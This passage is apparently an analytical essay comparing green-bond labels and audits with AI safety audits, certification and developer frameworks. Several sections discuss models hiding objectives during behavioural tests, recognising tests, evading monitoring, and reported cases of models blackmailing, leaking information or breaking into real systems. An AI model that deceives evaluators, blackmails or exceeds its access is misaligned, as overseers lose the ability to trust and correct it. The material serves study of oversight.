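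An audit of 43 runs is almost certain to reveal misbehaviour that occurs in a fifth of a model's runs, but has only a 4 per cent chance of revealing misbehaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand. An auditor needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Even then, the result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test.

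Nobody knows *q* for outcome claims. Gujarat's engineers could remeasure the soot, but no instrument measures whether an AI system is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI puts "the cart before the horse". Developers seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra considers auditing valuable, but a certificate for this kind of safety would need a standard that does not exist yet.

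### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 call for verifiable claims, has since proposed with dozens of co-authors that auditors check developers' claims and also judge their systems and practices against outside standards (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside a developer's own systems even if the developer never releases it.

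They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides, and its conclusions are mostly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, so that it relies less on the developer's statements and can assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
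- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave progressively less for the auditor to take on trust. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Neither level is feasible yet.

Auditors need deeper access at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues mention the inner workings of models, training processes, records of the company's decisions and its allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material that is too sensitive to share at all.

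The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a developer to fool the auditor. This suits a seller like Henide's greenwasher, who knows the truth and hides it. But an auditor that has ruled out deception may still share the developer's mistakes. If neither knows how to detect a hidden flaw, an AAL-4 audit would show that the developer sincerely believes its system is safe, even if it isn't. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

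### The case against behavioural testing

Most AI safety tests are behavioural, which means that a tester gives the model a task and watches what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of such testing can support the most serious safety claims. Their argument rests on four premises:

- Recent laws and codes require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't slip out of human control and has limited power to cause a catastrophe.
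- Behavioural tests show only what a model does, and can't reveal what it represents internally.
- A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
- Outside evaluators lack the access they would need to look inside the model, and the tools for doing so are not yet good enough to settle the question alone.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as those about bias or whether a model has a certain ability.

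Seth and Sankarapu seem to overstate what the law requires. Their inventory of 21 laws, codes and other documents separates what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify. California's SB 53, which they rate among the hardest to verify, mainly holds developers to their own frameworks and statements, so a developer can comply without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. However, a buyer who takes compliance as proof of safety would still be making the mistake Seth and Sankarapu describe.

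The premise about identical records is true of a model that hides perfectly. A less skilful model might reveal its objective during testing, so passing a test is evidence of safety, though not proof. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have a hidden objective and that testing would expose 70 per cent of those. Among the models that pass, the share with a hidden objective falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3 per cent. If every model with a hidden objective recognises the test and behaves well until it is over, the share stays at 10 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how well current models can hide their objectives, which logic alone can't determine.

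Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers leaked information or resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could tell a test from real use. Anthropic says one limitation of its own risk assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Training can also make a test less informative. As Cotra points out, a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned to do well on the benchmark. In the example, 10 of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and testing catches 7 of them. Suppose developers retrain those 7 until they pass, which removes the objective half the time and only hides it the other half. All 100 models now pass, and on average 6.5 of them still have a hidden objective, twice the share a buyer would expect from the test's accuracy.

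Looking inside the model seems promising. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If an audit were that accurate, with *q* at 0.95 and *e* at 0.01, any penalty between about 0.5 and 990 would separate honest sellers from liars in the running example.

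But an auditor who uses a probe has to judge a whole system from results on single answers. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of these but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in a hundred would be deceptive. Researchers also need examples of deception to test a probe on, and a new kind of deception may look different inside the model.

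Planting a known flaw is a better way to estimate *q*. In one blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Those with tools for looking inside the model did much better than a team denied access to the data, but because the weaker team also lacked the data, the comparison can't show how much the tools contributed. A natural flaw may also be harder to find than a planted one. Still, a regulator could occasionally give auditors a model with a planted flaw and count how often they find it, much as Gujarat's engineers re-measured the soot.

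The premise about access is becoming less true. Seth and Sankarapu based it on what evaluators could normally see in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic has since opened more of its records to METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 report concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous report, in February, rated this risk "very low". Anthropic classifies misalignment by whether it is a kind the company knows about and whether it affects a model's behaviour everywhere or only in certain situations. For each kind, it asks how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and whether staff would catch it in time.

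Much of this depends on the report's opening claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks on their behaviour. The lack of evidence for serious misalignment is reassuring if that claim is true, but an error there would make several of Anthropic's estimates wrong at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 10 per cent chance that staff fail to stop it. The risk is then 0.5 per cent. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the model is good at hiding, which would raise those two figures to 30 and 80 per cent and the risk to 24 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 24, or about 2.9 per cent, nearly six times as high.

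METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but could not check the evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

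The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

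An auditor can agree that a risk is low and still find the argument for that conclusion inadequate. The risk may be low because the models are too weak to do much harm, which would not show that the safeguards work. METR's agreement that the risk is low supports a claim about the models of July 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether the same safeguards would contain stronger models.

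An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also needs a test hard enough to find those limits, and such tests become harder to build as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

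METR had already agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the reasoning. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and crudely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden METR's objections to the reasoning.

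When METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, it saw much more, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers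 were unsure how to weigh it. METR therefore learned more about the company from deeper access but couldn't settle what the evidence meant, and the public had to trust its judgement.

### Developers that don't know their own type

In Henide's model, issuers know whether their bonds are green, but several of Anthropic's recent disclosures show that an AI developer can be wrong about its own risks without lying. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February report had overlooked the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on its models, where a gap in the filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic thinks it is very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it has corrected one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" and expects that there may be "other, similar issues unknown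 to us".

An outside audit can uncover such mistakes even before the auditor begins work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to show METR in August discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

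An auditor who finds a fault may still have to judge whether it lies in the model or in the test. People disagreed about what the incidents showed, even with the transcripts available. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

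A fee or a modest penalty will not deter a developer that believes its safety claim, so an audit has to produce information the developer lacks. A verdict of "fail" is less useful to such a developer than an account of what went wrong and how to reproduce it.

Developers also face less pressure to disclose when buyers are unsure what the developers know. Jung and Kwon worked out how. Suppose there are four equally common grades of AI system, worth 100, 97, 93 and 90, and only half of developers have run the test that reveals their grade. A tested developer can prove its result or hide it, but can't fake it. Buyers can't distinguish a developer that is hiding a result from one that has none.

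Developers that score 100 or 97 disclose their results. Untested systems are worth 95 on average, and systems with a hidden 93 or 90 are worth 91.5 on average. There are twice as many untested systems as hidden results, so buyers pay 93.8 for any system without a published result. A developer with a 93 therefore gains by staying silent, but it would disclose if buyers knew that every developer had run the test. If nine in ten developers had run it, buyers would pay only 91.5 for a system without a published result, and the developer with a 93 would disclose.

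Jung and Kwon showed that sellers disclose more as buyers become surer that they have information to disclose. Requiring every developer to run a standard test could therefore lead many to publish their results, even if publication remained voluntary. Buyers would need to know that developers had run the test, and an auditor can check that kind of process claim fairly well.

Developers can also choose not to find out whether their systems are safe. In the earlier example, safe systems are worth 100, unsafe ones are worth 90, and 40 per cent are unsafe. If no developer has tested, every system sells at 96. A developer that tests privately has a 60 per cent chance of proving its system safe and gaining 4, and it can hide a bad result, so the test is worth 2.4 to it. If every other developer tests, a system without a result sells at 90, so a 60 per cent chance of selling at 100 instead makes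 the test worth 6. If the test costs 4, either every developer tests or none does, depending on what they expect the others to do.

The law can give developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that finds a problem and says nothing loses the protection that California and Illinois give to good-faith mistakes, while a developer that never looked may keep it if a court considers its belief reasonable. A requirement to test removes that advantage.

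### Changes after certification

In Henide's model, a bond is permanently green or not green. A real bond's status is only slightly less stable, because the issuer spends the money once and a later check can establish where it went. An AI developer, however, can cut its safety work, update its model or rewrite its framework the day after the audit ends.

Suppose careful safety work costs a developer 3 a year and a yearly certificate earns it 10. If the auditor comes on a fixed date, the developer can save money by neglecting the work between visits. If the auditor can return unannounced and cancel the certificate, neglect is unprofitable only if the yearly chance of being caught is at least 30 per cent. An auditor that detects half of lapses would therefore have to revisit three in five developers each year.

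Honest developers change their systems too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it or people start using it differently. If a safe system has a 5 per cent chance each month of becoming unsafe through such a change, only 54 per cent of systems certified as safe are still safe a year later. Buyers who know this should then pay 95.4 for a system certified a year ago, down from 100 on the day of the audit.

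Audit findings can go out of date quickly. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's assessment applied, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as company culture periodically, review major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor fast-changing software continuously. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois suits only the slow-moving matters.

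When a developer rewrites its framework, it changes the standard that a process audit applies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers do this without telling readers. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, and the changelogs and announcements for each revision. The study traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. It counts a change as material if it affects, for example, how binding a commitment is, what it covers or what triggers it.

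For eight of the revisions, the developer published its own account of what had changed. These revisions contained 392 material changes. Zhu calls 64 per cent of them silent, meaning that someone who read only the account would not learn which way the commitment had changed. For about half of the silent changes, the account mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. The account did not mention the other half even in general terms, and these made up 30 per cent of all 392 changes. xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no account of them.

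Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Of these changes, 70 per cent were unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates research used to specify a doubling in speed. The company removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

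Developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks shrank less than this suggests. If these additions count as changes, just under half of all changes were weakenings. The share of silent changes also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. When Zhu counts whole sections instead of single commitments, 49 per cent of changes are silent, or 20 per cent if partly announced ones don't count as silent.

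A bigger concern is that Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu classified the changes independently. The models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether an account had announced them. Switching models changed the main figures by only a few points. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, since staff who write changelogs may simply be most eager to describe what they have added.

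Anthropic provides the best example and one of the most worrying. For five of its seven revisions, it published a marked-up comparison with the previous text, which lets readers see every edit. It did not do so for the largest revision, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes, 58 of them silent. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Calvin charges that version 3 gave up Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

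An auditor who checks compliance against the current text of a developer's framework would give the same clean report before and after the developer dropped a promise. The developer may have good reasons to drop a promise that turned out to be impractical. California requires developers to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that a justification explains why the framework changed but doesn't identify each changed commitment, and proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. The auditor could check that list against the old and new texts, and state on the certificate which version of the framework it audited.

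## Strict labels alongside lax ones

A developer that writes its own framework can lower the standard whenever it likes. One remedy is for somebody else to define a stricter label and leave the old one in use. The European Union has done this for green bonds since December 2024, and several proposals would do something similar for AI.

### When honest sellers switch

In the running example, all 100 bonds carry a free label and sell at 96. If a second label requires an audit that catches 90 per cent of false claims, any fee from 1 to 10 keeps liars out, and buyers who trust the label pay 100 for a bond that passes.

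At a fee of 3, a green issuer that switches keeps 97, so each one gains by switching whatever the others do. As they switch, the share of green bonds under the free label falls. A bond with only the free label is worth 94.3 once 30 of the 60 green issuers have switched, and 90 once all of them have. Buyers then take the free label as a sign that a bond is not green, although the label's wording has not changed.

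At a fee of 5, the first issuer to switch would keep only 95, so it doesn't switch. But if more than 20 green issuers switch, the price of bonds with the free label drops below 95 and the rest follow. At a fee of 8, more than 50 of the 60 would have to switch first. A strict label can therefore fail to attract issuers even if every green issuer could pass the audit, and its sponsor may have to recruit the first group by other means, such as a subsidy.

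Until that point, the free label is hardly bad news. If 12 green issuers have switched, it still fetches 95.5.

### Labels that buyers confuse

So far we have assumed that buyers know which label is strict. If they are only 75 per cent sure, they pay 97.5 for bonds with the label they think is strict and 92.5 for bonds with the other. The strict label then earns a green issuer 5 more than the lax one, so the issuer won't pay a fee above 5 for it. If buyers can't tell the labels apart at all, the strict label isn't worth any fee.

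Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, studied this problem for environmental labels on consumer goods. One website listed 363 such labels at the time. In their simplest example, a product's quality and the standard for a pass-or-fail label can each be anything from 0 to 100. If buyers know the standard, they value products with the label at 75 and products without it at 25, averaged over all possible standards. If they don't know it, they can't tell whether a label reflects a good product or an easy test, and the values move to 67 and 33.

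More labels make this worse, because a buyer who can't rank them learns only that a labelled product met the easiest standard, even if it met the hardest. The table extends the example to several labels, assuming that every product displays the toughest one it qualifies for.

| Number of labels | Value with a label | Value without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 4 | 58 | 17 |
| 10 | 54 | 8 |
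| Very many | 50 | 0 |

With ten labels, a seller would pay up to 46 to avoid being unlabelled, yet the label raises buyers' estimate to only 4 above the average of 50. Almost every seller pays for the label, so buyers learn almost nothing from it.

Uncertainty about how strict a label is does the most harm to good sellers with bad reputations. Suppose buyers think an AI safety certificate is equally likely to be strict, so that only safe systems pass, or worthless, so that every system passes. If they were already 90 per cent sure that a developer's system was safe, the certificate raises their confidence to 95 per cent. If they were only 20 per cent sure, it raises their confidence to only 33 per cent, because they conclude that the test is probably easy. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept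 him.

Reputation also affects which label a company picks. A company that buyers distrust wants the label its respected rival has, while the respected company wants to avoid labels that distrusted companies have adopted. This explains why the sponsors of a new label try to sign up the most reputable names first. It also suggests that a leading AI developer might abandon a good certificate once less trusted competitors had earned it.

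Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making one label "focal", so that buyers expect every company that qualifies to have it. This helps even if buyers remain unsure how demanding the label is. Making companies disclose whether they meet one particular standard has much the same effect. A clear ranking, such as the gold and silver grades for buildings' environmental design, also helps.

The model suits shoppers better than professional buyers, who have good reason to find out what a label requires. Most bond investors can probably learn that the EU's label is stricter than ICMA's. A hospital comparing an ISO 42001 certificate, an evaluator's report and a developer's own framework is more like the shopper, because the three cover different things and nobody has ranked them.

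### The European Green Bond label

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created the EU's strict label. An issuer that wants to call its debt a "European Green Bond" must spend the money on activities that meet the EU taxonomy, the EU's legal criteria for environmental sustainability. However, up to 15 per cent may go to activities for which the EU has not yet written detailed criteria, or to certain kinds of international support.

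Before selling the bond, the issuer must complete a standard factsheet and get a positive opinion on it from an outside reviewer. It then reports every year on where the money has gone, and a reviewer checks the final report once all the money is allocated. The issuer must also publish at least one report on the environmental impact, but a review of that report is optional. In the terms used for AI audits, the EU requires a check on the process but not on the outcome.

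The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) registers and supervises the reviewers. For the first 18 months, they only had to notify ESMA and make their "best efforts" to comply, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Green Bond Regulation* (2026). That arrangement ended in June, and ESMA now expects reviewers to have sound methods and a system for managing conflicts of interest (ESMA, 2026). ESMA's *External Reviewers of European Green Bonds* listed seven registered firms in October, including members of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch groups, and put the registration fee at €40,000. Reviewers may not suggest that ESMA endorses their opinions, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex.

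The main change since the 2021 proposal is that authorities can now punish issuers as well as reviewers, which answers Henide's objection.

| | 2021 proposal, as Henide read it | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the sale | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Review after the sale | No compulsory continuing review | Compulsory once the issuer has allocated all the money |
| Supervision of reviewers | ESMA, with fines | ESMA, with fines |
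| Penalties for issuers | None clearly stated | Fines, public naming and a ban on using the label for up to a year |

Each member state must let its authorities fine a company that breaks the rules. The maximum fine must be at least twice what the company gained, where the authorities can work that out, and at least €500,000 or 0.5 per cent of annual turnover. The fines apply to the duties on reports and reviews, not directly to the rule on how to spend the money. An issuer that spent the proceeds on a coal plant could probably still be fined, because it has to show in its allocation report that the money went to eligible uses.

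A flat maximum fine, like California's $1 million, deters less as the gain from lying grows. A fine linked to the gain avoids this problem. If an issuer keeps its gain but pays a fine of twice that amount when caught, lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent, whether the gain is €100,000 or €100 million. The turnover rule could be tougher still. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 0.5 per cent is €50 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of that fine is an expected loss of €500,000, more than the roughly €370,000 that a typical greenium saves on a ten-year bond for €100 million. But all these fines are maximums, and an authority may impose much less.

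### Uptake and price since 2025

Issuers have adopted the European Green Bond label slowly. In 2025 they sold 26 bonds under it, worth €19.2 billion, or 7.8 per cent of the value of all green bonds issued in the EU, according to *ESG Finance Report 4Q25* (2026) by AFME, a trade body for banks. The share rose to 12 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to AFME's *ESG Finance Report 1Q26* (2026). Suarez (2026), in *ESG Finance Report Q2 2026*, counts 29 new bonds in the first half of the year, more than in the whole of 2025.

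The early users were mostly organisations that investors already trusted or that could comply cheaply. The European Investment Bank, an EU institution, issued the largest single bond in both years. Foroni (2026), in *The EU Green Bond Standard after its first year*, counts 16 bonds from energy and network utilities among the first 35, and suggests that the first issuers were large, well organised and already investing in line with the taxonomy. This fits the advice to recruit reputable names first, but it also means the label has so far gone mainly to issuers that least needed it to convince investors.

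Many issuers that could qualify have not applied. IEEFA's *First year of European Green Bond Standard sets stage for growth* (2026) finds that the label covers only a small fraction of the investment that companies report as meeting the taxonomy. Investors therefore have little reason to treat an ordinary green label as a sign that the issuer could not qualify for the strict one, and the market seems to be well short of the tipping point in the running example.

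Henide expected the EU label to earn a higher premium than ordinary green bonds. The best early evidence is ABN AMRO's *EuGBs outperform regular green bonds*, which compares 22 of the EU-label bonds sold in 2025 with other bonds issued within a week of them. It measures how far above or below the bank's own estimate of a fair yield each issuer's offered yield had to be.

| Yield at issue compared with fair value (basis points) | EU label | Ordinary green bonds |
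|---|---|---|
| All issuers | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Non-financial companies | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Banks | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Public bodies | +0.5 | −1.3 |

The overall advantage of 1.2 basis points would save about €60,000 a year on a €500 million bond. It comes entirely from non-financial companies, while banks and public bodies did worse with the EU label than with an ordinary one. Investors may already trust a public bank's own pledge, which might explain the pattern, but the data include only two public bodies and a handful of banks. ABN AMRO is one of those banks, with three European Green Bonds. It acknowledges that there were too few bonds for a proper regression.

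The yields of EU-label bonds fell by a further 2.1 basis points relative to the market in the week after issue. That gain went to the investors who had bought them, so issuers may have sold the bonds too cheaply.

Henide also expected stricter rules to raise confidence and make green bonds in general more valuable. But Suarez reports that the premium on sustainable bonds shrank from 1.27 basis points in March 2026 to 0.44 in June. A new label used by a tenth of the market can't have caused much of that decline, but it hasn't reversed it either. Foroni considers it too early to say whether the EU label earns a measurable premium or changes what gets financed.

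### Issuers with modest green projects

Henide sees a drawback to strict rules even if they work. Some issuers have what he calls "light green" projects, which help the environment a little but would not meet a demanding standard. A strict label excludes these issuers even though they are not greenwashers. Henide asks whether an imperfect market with some light green commitments might be better than a perfect one with none.

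Adding a third type of bond shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30 bonds are fully green and worth 100, 30 are light green and worth 95, and 40 are not green and worth 90. Under a free label they all sell at 94.5. A light green issuer spends 3 honouring its modest pledge, so it keeps 91.5, more than the 90 it would get from an ordinary bond. If the fully green issuers then leave for a strict label, the price under the free label drops to 92.1. The light green issuer would keep only 89.1, so it gives up the label and perhaps the project too.

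A second, easier grade could keep these issuers in. If an audit that catches 90 per cent of false claims confirms light green bonds for a fee of 1, their issuers keep 91 after paying for the audit and the project, while a non-green issuer that tried to cheat would expect only 89.5. A second grade works only if buyers understand how it differs from the first. The EU has taken a small step in this direction by offering optional disclosure templates for green bonds that don't use its label.

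Issuers that drop a label may still carry on with the project. *Emerging Market Sustainable Bonds*, a report from IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, finds that issuers are still making green investments but choosing not to label them. It attributes this partly to political opposition and to disclosure rules that cost more than the label earns. This makes Henide's worry less serious for the environment, although investors lose a way to find such projects.

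### Smaller AI developers

A strict AI certificate could exclude small developers because much of an audit's cost does not depend on the size of the client. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year and a certificate adds 1 per cent to revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 million would gain only $200,000, so it wouldn't apply even if its system were safe. If customers took the missing certificate as a bad sign, the developer would lose sales to a larger rival that was no safer.

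California, New York and Illinois avoid part of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A customer who knows the threshold won't be alarmed when a small company has no published framework. But a small developer can still build a dangerous system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the main decisions California still faces.

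Grading by danger would be fairer than grading by revenue. A start-up whose software sorts invoices resembles a light green issuer, in that it can't show excellent protection against biological weapons and doesn't need to. It could earn a lower grade by showing that its system lacks dangerous abilities, which should usually cost less than proving that safeguards against them work. A company that builds on a larger developer's certified model might need an audit only of what it has added, if it left the model's safeguards unchanged.

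### From disclosure duties to a standards body

AI rules now range from purely voluntary frameworks, which are about as strict as ICMA's principles, to proposals for compulsory testing.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). Ziosi describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence before they commit to stricter rules that might prove ineffective.

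These laws make a label compulsory but let each developer write most of its contents. Buyers therefore face a separate standard for each developer, and *Label Confusion* predicts that labels are least informative in this situation. California has not yet decided how detailed the frameworks must be. That decision may matter more to buyers than the fines, because they can compare rival frameworks only if those frameworks are specific.

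Federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supports it, and that Anthropic's Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay, modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

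FINRA is a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms and supervised by a federal agency. It writes rules for the firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its authority depends on the law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. An AI body that developers could leave at will would have much less power. It would be more like ICMA, though with a laboratory for testing.

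| Arrangement | Must leading developers take part? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | No | Only if the developer invites one |
| California and New York laws | Yes | State officials, with no compulsory audit |
| Illinois law from 2028 | Yes | Yearly audit |
| White House accord | They have promised to | External auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Evaluators inside the company |
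| Standards body (proposed) | Undecided | Tests before release |

### A voluntary strict label or a compulsory one

Careful developers can start using a voluntary strict label now, and if its tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, they can drop it without waiting for lawmakers. This is a serious possibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are very hard to build, and that experts hardly agree on which risks matter most. A compulsory label would impose the same mistakes on every developer, and small ones might not survive them. It would also need a much more accurate audit, as the earlier example of a ban on uncertified systems showed.

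Voluntary labels depend on a reward, however, and the EU's experience suggests it may be small. They also let the worst sellers keep selling. Suppose, as before, that each unsafe system does 26 more harm to outsiders than a safe one. A perfect voluntary label identifies all 40 unsafe systems, but some customers will still buy them at 90. If all 40 stay in use, the extra harm is 1,040. A compulsory audit that catches only half of them reduces the extra harm to 520. If that audit also fails one safe system in ten, it keeps 6 safe systems off the market.

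Whether the audit should be compulsory depends on how much those 6 systems would have been worth and how bad the harm is. A voluntary label should be enough for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor restaurant advice, because the customer bears most of the loss. The case for compulsion is much stronger when a system could help someone attack a power grid, since the people at risk never saw the label.

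Compulsory and voluntary labels can also work together. A law could require every frontier developer to pass a short list of tests for severe risks, and leave stricter certificates for reliability or privacy to the market. Harbaugh and colleagues show that this need not crowd out useful information, because companies can still add voluntary labels to a compulsory one. The EU has so far not made its green bond label compulsory, so an issuer can still sell an ordinary green bond without it.

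A FINRA-style body could run the compulsory tests, but its largest members might favour tests that they pass easily and smaller rivals can't afford. A public agency would therefore need the power to reject the body's rules, as one already can with FINRA's. The body would also need to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't by themselves change how companies behave, and that developers should have to fix the faults testers find. Without such a duty, a developer could fail a test, publish the result and release the model anyway, and Bogen warned that evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".
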